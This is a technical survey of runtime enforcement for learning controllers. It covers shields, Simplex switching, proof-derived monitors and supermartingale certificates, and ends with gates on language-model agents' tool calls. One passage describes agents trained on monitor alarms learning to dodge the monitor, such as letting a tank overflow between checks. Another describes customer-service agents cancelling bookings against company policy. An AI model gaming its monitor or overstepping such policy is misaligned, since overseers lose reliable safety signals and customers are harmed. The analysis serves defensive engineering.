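### Halting the system

The theory of enforcement comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating-system protections work this way. In one example, a program must not send messages after reading a file. The enforcer runs an automaton with two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after. The second state has no transition for sending a message,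 so the enforcer terminates the program if it tries to send one.

Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. The enforcer observes a single run and has no information about how it will continue. It must reject a trace that breaks a rule now, even if a later step could repair the violation, because the program might stop before taking that step. For example, an enforcer can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

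Some requirements concern how different runs of a program compare. For example, a program leaks a secret if its output would have been different with a different secret, and a single trace does not contain that information.

Even some safety properties cannot be enforced just by halting the program. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Halting would work if the limit were a number of program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. The tank has the same problem as Schneider's example, because water keeps flowing through an open valve after the controller stops.

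### Holding back and inserting actions

An enforcer can do more if it can change the sequence of actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies enforcers that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It requires an enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. Transparency is needed because an enforcer that blocked everything would often be sound.

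Suppose a program that takes any action must eventually write an audit record. An enforcer that can only halt the program must either block the first action, even if a record would have followed, or allow it and risk that no record follows. The stronger enforcer holds back every action while letting the program continue as if the actions had taken effect. When the program writes the record, the enforcer releases them all. If the program never writes it, none of the actions take effect, so the rule is not broken.

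Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for every renewal property, provided that doing nothing is allowed and a program can check whether a finite trace is valid. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. These properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, but not the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program can keep opening the next file before it closes the previous one, so the enforcer may never reach a point where all files are closed and it can release the actions.

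Holding back actions also works only if the program can continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that an enforcer cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Likewise, the tank's enforcer cannot pretend to open the valve, because the level will not rise.

### Events outside the enforcer's control

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that an enforcer can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as a clock tick. They illustrate the difference with two rules:

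- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. An enforcer can ensure this by refusing logins until enough time has passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. An enforcer that can only halt the system cannot ensure this. If three units have passed without a delivery, the next clock tick breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot prevent the tick.

In general, halting a system can enforce a rule only if events outside the enforcer's control can never turn an acceptable trace into a violation. Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can check this condition for rules described by finite automata, but no algorithm can check it for every rule described by the more expressive context-free languages.

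The tank's rule "always below 100 litres" fails the condition, because the inflow can raise the level to 100 litres after the agent has opened the valve. The shield therefore enforces a stricter rule that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Only the agent can break this rule, so the shield can always prevent a violation. When the tank is almost empty, the shield has to open the valve itself rather than only block actions.

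### Reading the trace or solving a game

Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two methods of enforcement. Trace-based enforcement changes the system's behaviour only when the observed trace is about to break the rule. Game-based enforcement, which shields use, also accounts for what the environment could still do, and intervenes while the system can still avoid every possible violation.

Trace-based enforcement makes sense for most ordinary software, because an environment that could force a violation may never do so, and then there is no reason to interfere. For a physical system, waiting may be fatal. The car in the earlier example approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. A trace-based enforcer that checks the car every quarter of a second would step in about 5 metres from the wall, when the car could reach the wall before the next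 check. Even with full braking from there, the car would crash at nearly 18 metres per second.

A shield is a monitor that limits which actions the agent can take, but it enforces a stricter rule than the original specification. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always guarantees the original one but may also forbid harmless runs. The safety game keeps these unnecessary restrictions to the minimum that the environment model permits.

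### A simple controller in reserve

An enforcer that overrules a controller needs a safe action to use instead. The Simplex architecture gets it from a second controller. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed Simplex to replace software in industrial and defence systems without shutting them down, as they describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. Upgrading a minority of the copies then had no effect because the old ones outvoted them, and upgrading the majority made the whole system fail if the new version had a bug.

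Simplex combines different controllers that can all meet the basic requirements, so a proven one can take over if a new one fails. A learning agent presents a similar problem because every policy update puts untested software in control.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but verified. A verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

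Engineers often cannot check a steering command's correctness in this way, but they can check whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

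Engineers do not have to verify the complex controller, but they must prove that it cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software. They must also prove that the fallback always runs on time and works correctly under the assumed faults.

### When to switch

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots, give an exact switching rule. Let S be a safe set that the system never leaves while the fallback controller is running. A decision module checks the state every Δ seconds, and the fallback runs at least once in each such interval. The rule is:

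```
learned controller in charge:  switch to the fallback if any actions
                               could take the system out of S within 2Δ
fallback in charge:            switch back if the state is in S′
otherwise:                     no change
```

S′ is a smaller set inside S. From any state in S′, the system stays in S for at least 2Δ, whatever actions the learned controller takes.

The rule looks ahead by 2Δ because the decision module may detect a danger late and the fallback needs time to respond. Suppose a check shows that the system cannot leave S within 2Δ. The learned controller then keeps control until the next check, Δ seconds later. If that check detects a danger, the system still cannot leave S for another Δ seconds, and the fallback will run at least once in that time. With a look-ahead of only Δ, the system could already be at the edge of S by the next check.

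For the car, S contains all states in which the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance, speed²/16. Suppose the learned controller can accelerate by up to a = 4 metres per second every second. In the worst case, it accelerates fully for 2Δ seconds before the fallback brakes. At speed v, the decision module therefore has to switch if

```
distance  <  2Δv + 2aΔ²  +  (v + 2aΔ)² / 16
```

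The first two terms are the distance the car covers before braking, and the last is the braking distance at its new speed. The table shows the result for a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Time between checks, Δ | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Switch below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 2.0 m | 26.0 m | 28.0 m |
| 0.25 s | 10.5 m | 30.25 m | 40.75 m |
| 0.5 s | 22.0 m | 36.0 m | 58.0 m |

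Suppose Δ is 0.25 seconds and a check finds the car 41 metres from the wall, just above the limit. The learned controller keeps control and accelerates fully. At the next check, the car is 35.9 metres from the wall and travelling at 21 metres per second. The limit at that speed is about 44 metres, so the decision module switches to the fallback. If the fallback takes another quarter of a second to act, it starts braking at 30.5 metres and 22 metres per second. The car needs 30.25 metres to stop, so it comes to rest 25 centimetres from the wall.

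If the brakes responded instantly and the checks were continuous, the learned controller could keep control until the car was 25 metres away. With checks every half second, it loses control at the first check that finds the car less than 58 metres away. More than half of that distance comes from the delay between checks and the worst-case assumption about acceleration.

### Handing control back

Early versions of Simplex had no systematic way to return control to the complex controller. Desai and colleagues also require the fallback to bring the system into S′ eventually and keep it there for at least Δ seconds. Safety does not depend on this requirement, but without it the learned controller might never regain control.

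The car above does not meet the condition. With Δ = 0.25, a stationary car must be at least 0.75 metres from the wall before the learned controller can take over again, because it could drive half a metre before the fallback acts and then need another quarter of a metre to brake. The car has stopped 0.25 metres from the wall, and a fallback that can only brake will leave it there. The engineers would have to give the fallback a way to reverse.

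They also have to choose the size of S′. With a larger S′, control returns sooner, but the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Desai and colleagues leave this choice and the choice of Δ to the programmer.

SOTER was tested on a surveillance drone. Under some of the controllers supplied with its autopilot, the drone overshot its targets at high speed and collided with obstacles. In *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, Desai, Qadeer and Seshia show a flight in which the fallback takes over several times and returns control each time, so the drone completes its mission. The experiments assumed that obstacles were stationary and at known positions, that there was no wind, and that errors in position estimates were bounded.

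The drone has separate modules for route planning, battery safety and flight control, each with its own fallback. If each module meets its conditions and no two control the same output, the whole system satisfies all their safety requirements. According to *SOTER on ROS* (2020), earlier frameworks often protected the entire system with a single switch, which made monitors for distributed robots very hard to design.

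### During training and afterwards

The proof of the switching rule does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions. It only requires a complete list of the actions the controller could take. Engineers can therefore use the same switch for an untrained agent and a finished policy, and updating the policy does not invalidate the proof. The same is true of a shield.

A needless intervention lowers performance at that moment, and during training it also removes experience that the agent could have learned from. If the monitor checks every half second, an agent driving at 20 metres per second has to hand over control at the first check made less than 58 metres from the wall, so it gets little practice at that speed close to the wall. If engineers later make the checks more frequent, the agent will stay in control in situations that it has rarely handled.

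An exploring agent is also likely to trigger the fallback much more often than a finished policy. The fallback is therefore part of normal operation during training, and its weaknesses influence what the agent learns. Once the policy is fixed, engineers can count the fallback's interventions and investigate each one as they would any other fault.

### Systems that mix motion and switching

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, as when a car switches from cruising to braking. Könighofer and colleagues explain that no algorithm can compute the least restrictive enforcer for every hybrid system. Researchers therefore either use simpler dynamics or accept an enforcer that blocks more than necessary. Goorden and others took the first approach to control storm-water ponds, using a model in which mode changes depend only on clocks. They computed the least restrictive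 controller for this model and let a learning agent choose among the actions the controller allowed.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer for rules written as hybrid automata. Each automaton has a finite number of modes, and each mode has equations for the continuous motion and conditions for staying in the mode. The system under control issues one command per time step. The enforcer can suppress or delay a command, and it can insert one of its own between two steps if the current mode's conditions are about to fail.

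The enforcer was tested on a simulated cruise control with a faulty controller. The car starts at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind a car driving at a constant 50 kilometres an hour, and must stay more than 10 metres behind it. Without the enforcer, the car eventually gets too close. The table shows how the enforcer intervened.

| Time | Distance | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
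|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | accelerate | delayed it until the distance passed 100 m, at 1.29 s |
| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | none | inserted "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | accelerate | suppressed it |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | none | inserted "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds, the car was 55.6 metres behind the other one and still slowing down. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, much less than the one-second time step. An enforcer that could act only once a second would have had to insert "cruise" and "decelerate" earlier or later than the rule required.

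Sarwar and colleagues have so far tested the method only in simulation, in one scenario where the lead car never brakes. The method works only for classes of hybrid automata whose reachable states an algorithm can calculate. It also requires a safe command to be available whenever a mode's conditions are about to fail, because otherwise the enforcer has nothing to insert.

### The cost of needless interventions

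The cruise control also shows how cautious an enforcer can be. When it suppressed the command at 9 seconds, the car was closing in at about 5.5 metres per second. At the braking limit of 6 metres per second squared that Sarwar and colleagues use to set their thresholds, the car needed only about 2.5 metres to match the other car's speed, and it had 69 metres before it would break the 10-metre rule. The enforcer was transparent with respect to the automaton, which forbids acceleration at that distance, but the automaton is much stricter than the original rule. Some of the extra distance would be useful if the other car braked.

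More computation can reduce such caution. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Simplex by Bak and others that calculates the reachable states while the system runs. These calculations took tens of milliseconds and let the complex controller stay in control in many more situations.

It is hard to tell which enforcers are least intrusive. Könighofer and colleagues complained in 2022 that experiments are difficult to compare because researchers use different problems and a standard benchmark set was only beginning to form. They also considered the usual measures, such as computing time and the expressiveness of the specification language, unsuitable for enforcers that inevitably block some harmless actions. Existing test environments for safe reinforcement learning did not reflect the requirements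 of enforcement.

Later work offers better measures. Heck and colleagues report both how many of an agent's choices a shield allows and how much risk remains, and the runway study by Dario and colleagues counts the correct answers that a monitor rejects. The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, also from 2022, compares several ways of correcting an action on the same two tasks. But these studies mostly compare closely related methods. Könighofer and colleagues had noted that reachability analysis and barrier functions are hard to compare, and none of the three studies shows which of the two interferes less for the same level of safety.

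## How do proofs made in training and checks made in operation support each other?

The switching rule for the car assumes that the brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If worn brakes slow it by only 6, the car needs about 40 metres to stop from 22 metres per second, and the fallback in the earlier example had only 30.5 metres. The proof then no longer applies to the car. A monitor can check for such failures if engineers know exactly what the proof assumes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that derives these monitors from the verified model.

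### Monitors derived from a proof

ModelPlex works with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. Engineers describe the system as a loop in which the controller acts and the physical state then changes according to differential equations. They usually verify a rule that permits many safe actions, so one proof covers many controllers. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains this with a vehicle that sets its own speed, much like the robot on the rail.

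Suppose the robot must stay below position s = 1 and chooses a new speed a at least every T seconds. The rule permits any speed with s + T·a < 1. If the robot is below 1 when it chooses, it is still below 1 at the next choice, so by induction it never reaches the end. This covers runs of any length. ModelPlex turns the model into two checks:

```
controller monitor:  s + T·a < 1, and the controller has not altered s
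model monitor:       the action was allowed, and
                     new s = old s + a·t  for some t between 0 and T
```

The controller monitor checks an action before it takes effect, and the model monitor checks afterwards whether the robot moved as the equations predict. With T = 0.5, a robot at 0.5 that chooses speed 0.8 should be at 0.90 half a second later. If wind adds 0.1 to its speed, it will be at 0.95 instead, and the model monitor will report a mismatch. At speed 0.98, the same wind would carry the robot to 1.04, so the model monitor would report the mismatch too late.

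Engineers can avoid this by including the wind in the model. With gusts of up to 0.1, the rule becomes s + T·(a + 0.1) < 1. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer insist on covering every possible disturbance, because one with a probability of only 5 per cent may still occur on a long drive.

KeYmaera X also proves that the monitors are correct. A monitor may be too strict and raise false alarms, but the safety proof covers every action that passes the monitor. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof to the executable program. Safety then depends only on whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check during operation.

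### What the learner may do when the model fails

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), use both monitors to restrict a learning agent. Their method, justified speculative control, follows this rule at every step:

```
if the last step passed the model monitor:
    choose among the actions that pass the controller monitor
otherwise:
    choose any action
```

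As long as the model is accurate, the controller monitor works like a preemptive shield. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment always behaves as modelled, every state the agent reaches while learning is safe, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

Once the model fails, the agent is allowed to take any action, even one the controller monitor would have blocked, because the list of safe actions came from a model that turned out to be wrong. In a refined version, the agent earns reward for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. This encourages the agent to return to conditions the model covers but doesn't guarantee that it will.

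Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that can brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The table shows the number of runs in which the car crashed, lost the car ahead by braking too often, or followed it steadily.

| Agent | Training steps | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
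|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| Restricted | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unrestricted | 1,000 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Unrestricted | 100,000 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The restricted agent never crashed, during training or afterwards, but even after 100,000 steps it fell behind and lost the car ahead from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unrestricted agent, but their figures show the opposite. The restricted agent did follow steadily from more states than the unrestricted one, though still from fewer than 4 per cent, so the monitors mostly replaced crashes with harmless failures.

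In a second experiment, the gap between the cars had a 5 per cent chance of suddenly shrinking by two units, which the model did not allow for. The restricted policy then crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, while the unrestricted one crashed from more than 10,500. Rewarding the agent for returning to modelled conditions made little difference, reducing the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34 at the highest disturbance level. Fulton and Platzer describe their experiments as preliminary.

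When the model differs only slightly from reality, it is hard to justify letting the learning system act without any limits. A light wind on the rail only slightly lowers the safe speed, so the original speed limit is still much better than none. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that earlier methods, including their own, give no formal guarantee once the model fails.

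*Safe AI for CPS* describes an agent that starts with several candidate models and discards those that its observations contradict. It takes only actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models. On the rail, the robot could start with one model for calm conditions and one for wind, and obey the stricter limit until it had ruled out wind. This protects the robot only if one of the candidates is correct.

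### A neural network on the highway

Prebet and colleagues applied these ideas to a neural network that drives a simulated car in a single lane. Their proof covers trips of any length, with reaction times and braking forces that vary within known limits. The controlled car must always be able to stop behind the car ahead, even if the car ahead brakes with maximum force and the controlled car's brakes deliver only the minimum.

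In 1,000 tests in which the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network alone crashed 996 times. It never crashed when a monitor replaced its unsafe actions with those of a fallback controller, or when a shield picked the allowed action that the network rated highest. Both methods raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5.

The model monitor was less successful. The simulator differed so much from the verified model that a strict monitor would have disabled the shield in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the car was in a state from which the proof guarantees safety. This kept the shield working, but the system no longer checked whether the cars moved as assumed in the proof.

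They also found that the simulator's default "brake" action only lowers a target speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up when told to brake, because its new target would be 15. They trained their own network with a different setting.

### Searching for a certificate

Proofs in KeYmaera X usually need some manual work. Computers can do more of the search for a proof if the proof is a certificate, a function over states whose checkable properties prove that a policy is safe or reaches its goal. For the car, one such certificate is the barrier function h, which is the distance from the wall minus the braking distance. If every state with h ≥ 0 leads only to states with h ≥ 0, a car that starts with h ≥ 0 never crashes. The verifier therefore only has to check single steps instead of whole runs.

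A learner can find the policy and the certificate together:

1. The learner proposes a policy and a certificate, which may both be neural networks.
2. A verifier searches for a state in which the certificate's condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its training data and adjusts the policy, the certificate or both.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the policy is safe.

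Suppose the learner proposes h together with a policy that brakes fully once the car is within 20 metres of the wall. The verifier returns a counterexample in which the car is 25 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. In that state h is zero and the policy does not brake, so h becomes negative. If the learner changes the policy to brake from 25 metres, the verifier can return a state in which the car is 56.25 metres away and travelling at 30 metres per second, so the learner has to make braking depend on speed.

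The resulting proof does not depend on how the learner found the policy, because the final check covers every state. However, the loop may never end. If it does not end, the policy may be unsafe, or the chosen type of certificate may be too simple to prove it safe.

### Certificates for random systems

In a random system, even a good policy can fail by chance, so a certificate can only limit what happens on average. A supermartingale certificate is a function f over states whose expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. To prove safety, f must also be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of f in the starting state.

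To see why, follow the value of f during a run and freeze it as soon as the system enters an unsafe state. The frozen value still does not rise on average. After any number of steps n:

```
f(start)  ≥  expected frozen value after n steps
          ≥  1 · P(unsafe within n steps) + 0 · P(safe so far)
          =  P(unsafe within n steps)
```

Since this holds for every n, it also holds for a run without end. This is a simple form of Ville's inequality.

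Suppose a robot on a wide ledge is x steps from the edge. Each move takes it one step away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3. The function f(x) = 1/2ˣ equals 1 at the edge. A move away halves it and a move closer doubles it, so its expected next value is

```
2/3 · f/2  +  1/3 · 2f  =  f
```

A robot that starts 10 steps from the edge therefore falls with probability at most 1/1024, or about 0.1 per cent. If wind raises the probability of moving closer to 0.4, f rises by an average of 10 per cent per move, so the proof no longer holds. The true probability of falling is then (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent.

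### Testing a certificate during operation

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a certificate still holds after deployment. In a system without randomness, a single step that violates the certificate would show that it doesn't. But on the ledge, f doubles in a third of the moves even when the proof is valid, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many moves.

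It does this by betting. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the certificate will change by more than the proof allows. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and afterwards it updates its capital:

```
score W      =  (observed change in f − allowed average change) / B
new capital  =  capital · (1 + λW)
```

The number B is large enough that W never falls below −1, so the capital cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected score is at most zero, so the capital cannot rise on average under any choice of stakes and is itself a supermartingale. By the same inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ.

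With δ = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5 per cent over the whole period of operation, however long. If the monitor instead ran a separate test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at every step, it would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that moves 0.01 units towards its target with probability 3/4 and otherwise slips back by the same distance. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. They set B to 0.02, so a forward step scores −1/4 and a slip 3/4. With a constant stake of 0.5, a forward step multiplies the capital by 0.875 and a slip by 1.375.

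If one step in four is a slip, the average factor is exactly 1. If a slope raises the probability of slipping to 0.5, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the probability rises only to 0.3, reaching 20 takes about 470 steps even with the best constant stake.

This monitor can give evidence about liveness properties, such as "the robot will eventually reach its target", by detecting that the proof no longer holds. An alarm does not mean that the robot will fail, because it might still reach the target or a different certificate might hold.

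Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the stake from past scores. One weights all stored scores equally, one favours recent scores, and one favours scores from similar states. The table shows how many of 50 runs triggered an alarm in three simulated control systems with δ = 0.05.

| Disturbance | Equal weights | Recent scores | Similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 |
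| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the building and the tanks, the certificate failed only in some states but held on average over the run. Only the monitor that grouped similar states could detect these failures. It typically needed 3,043 observations for the smaller heating loss and 732 for the larger one.

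The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate is valid. The controller weakened by 5 per cent violated its certificate at every step, yet each monitor failed to raise an alarm in most runs. In tests on 16 learned pairs of controller and certificate under changed conditions, the monitor that grouped similar states raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs, and the other two in about 11 per cent. Some of the runs without an alarm may have contained no violation. Giacobbe and colleagues leave for future work how to respond to an alarm, for example by switching on a shield or repairing the certificate.

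### Proving a simpler program instead

A learned policy may be too complex to verify even with a certificate. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, verify a simple program that imitates it and use this program as a shield. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the program can be a single line that calculates the control action from the angle η and the angular velocity ω:

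```
action  =  −12.05 η − 5.87 ω
```

Their algorithm picks a starting state that no verified program covers yet and adjusts the coefficients until the program behaves much like the network in simulation. It then searches for a polynomial E that is positive in all unsafe states, is at most zero in the starting states, and never rises from one step to the next. If it finds no such polynomial, it tries again with a smaller region around the starting state. Once programs and their polynomials cover all starting states, it combines them into one program with several branches. The algorithm may never finish, but Zhu and colleagues obtained a verified program for each of their 15 test systems.

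During operation, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. If E is at most zero in that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the verified program chooses the action. This resembles Simplex, but the algorithm finds both the fallback controller and the region where that controller is safe.

In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, networks without a shield violated the safety requirement in 8 of the 15 systems. The shields prevented every violation. For a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, the shield intervened only 65 times and prevented all 60 failures. The worst case was an oscillator with 18 variables, where the network failed in 371 runs and the shield intervened 93,703 times. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

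The shields increased the running time by 2 to 21 per cent. The verified programs could also control the systems alone, but performed worse than the shielded networks. On average, the program took 1,913 steps to stabilise a pole on a moving cart, while the shielded network took 681.

Engineers can also replace the shield without retraining the network. After Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole by 15 centimetres, their algorithm produced a new shield in 239 seconds. Training a network of that size had taken at least 1,500 seconds.

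The proof applies to a model that advances in steps of a hundredth of a second and assumes a constant rate of change within each step. Zhu and colleagues note that this approximation can be inaccurate for some systems. Prebet and colleagues had a similar problem in their highway simulator, where the car crashed in some tests despite full braking, even though their proof rules this out. Those crashes disappeared when they simulated the motion in finer steps.

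Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replace the polynomial with a simpler test. Their shield for a small drone calculates

```
k  =  −0.48 η − 1.29 ω
```

and overrules the network only if its command differs from k by more than 0.59. An optimisation algorithm chooses this threshold to avoid needless interventions. In tests on eight systems, these shields corrected every unsafe command. Compared with those of Zhu and colleagues, they added less than half as much running time, used about a quarter of the memory and intervened about a third less often.

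### Using a shield only where the policy might fail

A proof can also show where a system does not need a shield. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents for each of two navigation tasks. The five best agents for the simpler task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each of them act unsafely. A full shield prevented collisions and changed fewer than 9 per cent of the actions on average, but it made the system 31 to 40 times slower.

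To run the shield less often, Corsi and colleagues first divide the possible inputs into regions and use random samples to estimate where the policy is safe. A verifier then checks the regions that appear safe and reclassifies as unsafe any in which it finds a counterexample. This leaves about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, so another algorithm merges them into fewer, larger ones. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input falls into one of these merged regions. They may include some safe inputs, which adds running time but does not weaken the guarantee.

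In the simpler task, the shield was active 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and the system ran 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. This slowdown was large partly because the shield had to enforce 1,000 formulas. In the second task, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification in the second task to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

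The method suits a finished policy better than one that is still learning. Verification took about two hours for each policy in the simpler task, and any change to the network can make a verified region unsafe.

### Using alarms for retraining

Monitoring can also improve the learner. An alarm marks a situation that the system may have handled badly, so engineers can record the situation, determine the correct response and add both to the training data. An increase in alarms can be a reason to retrain the system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports that feedback from safety monitors during training can make reinforcement learning converge much faster.

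Sometimes the monitor needs to change as well. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, Lukina (2023) points out that a monitor may miss problems outside its specification. She proposes that human operators investigate failures and that the monitor adapt to their feedback. For neural networks, active learning can make this efficient by selecting the cases where a human answer would be most useful.

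Training data chosen only from alarms is biased, because it leaves out the errors that the monitor misses. For example, a monitor that detects unfamiliar images adds few of the familiar images that the network gets wrong. Retraining can also invalidate the monitor. Engineers have to recalibrate a conformal bound and rebuild a box monitor, which relies on internal values of the network that change with every update. They can keep a ModelPlex controller monitor, because its proof does not depend on the policy.

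Prebet and colleagues tried to improve their highway network by retraining it. They used the controller monitor as a specification and searched for states in which the network's action would violate it. The verifier found 14,917 regions containing such states. They concluded that cars rarely braked hard in the simulator, so they added more emergency stops and more varied starting positions to the training. They also made the network smaller to make it easier to verify.

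The new network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with emergency stops. However, the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions that the tests had not reached, and simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes.

A system trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to satisfy the monitor without meeting the requirement, because training that rewards only the absence of alarms rewards undetected violations as much as compliance. If a monitor checks the water level once a second, for example, an agent could learn to let the tank overflow briefly between checks. A network trained to avoid alarms from a box monitor could learn to produce ordinary internal values for unfamiliar images and still misclassify them.

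The number of alarms becomes a poor measure of safety when a system is trained to avoid them. Suppose a system violates its requirement 1,000 times and the monitor detects 900 violations. If training removes only the violations that the monitor can detect, the alarms fall to zero while 100 violations remain. Further training could increase the number of undetected violations if they earn more reward.

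This risk is small if passing the monitor provably implies meeting the requirement, as with a ModelPlex controller monitor whose model is accurate. It is greater if the monitor relies on noisy sensors, a learned model or an indirect sign of failure. Engineers can reduce the risk by evaluating the system with a check that was not used in training.

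## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools. The model writes text, and when that text contains a tool call, such as `transfer(Bob, 100)`, other software executes the call and returns the result as text. The water tank's agent had two actions, but a language-model agent can write any email or program, and its environment may be a company's systems or the whole internet. Nobody has a finite abstraction of such an environment, so engineers cannot compute a shield for everything the agent does.

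Proving that the language model itself is correct is hard because the model is so large and its correct behaviour is difficult to specify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends concentrating proofs on the components and interfaces whose correct behaviour can be specified.

The tool call is one such interface. Amazon Web Services' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model cannot affect the outside world directly, because other software has to carry out its calls. A program can check a call's name and arguments exactly, so engineers can state rules such as "no payment without approval", "at most 500 dollars a day to any recipient" or "no messages after the user withdraws permission". They have no comparable definition of "do not mislead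 the customer".

Many tools do not check such rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel non-refundable bookings because the booking tool accepts any well-formed call. The company's policy exists only as text that the model is supposed to follow, and no error message appears when the model violates it.

### Which rules can a gate enforce?

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses gates, which are programs that allow, block or replace each tool call before it takes effect. The example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

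- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws access.

As in Ligatti and colleagues' theory, the gate must prevent every violation and leave runs that obey the rule unchanged. Ray assumes that calls cannot be undone and that the gate receives correct answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on the list. Under these assumptions, a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise from the calls so far whether a violation has occurred. To recognise violations, the gate may use a finite number of states, a few stored values and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient.

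To enforce such a rule, the gate blocks any call that would complete a violation. Blocking a call never breaks the rule (an assistant that makes no transfers cannot exceed a spending limit, for example), so the gate doesn't have to look ahead. The tank's shield does, because the tank can overflow even while its agent does nothing.

Like Schneider's enforcers, such a gate cannot enforce rules that are not safety properties. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate may allow a payment that is never confirmed, or disrupt a run by blocking a payment that would have been confirmed.

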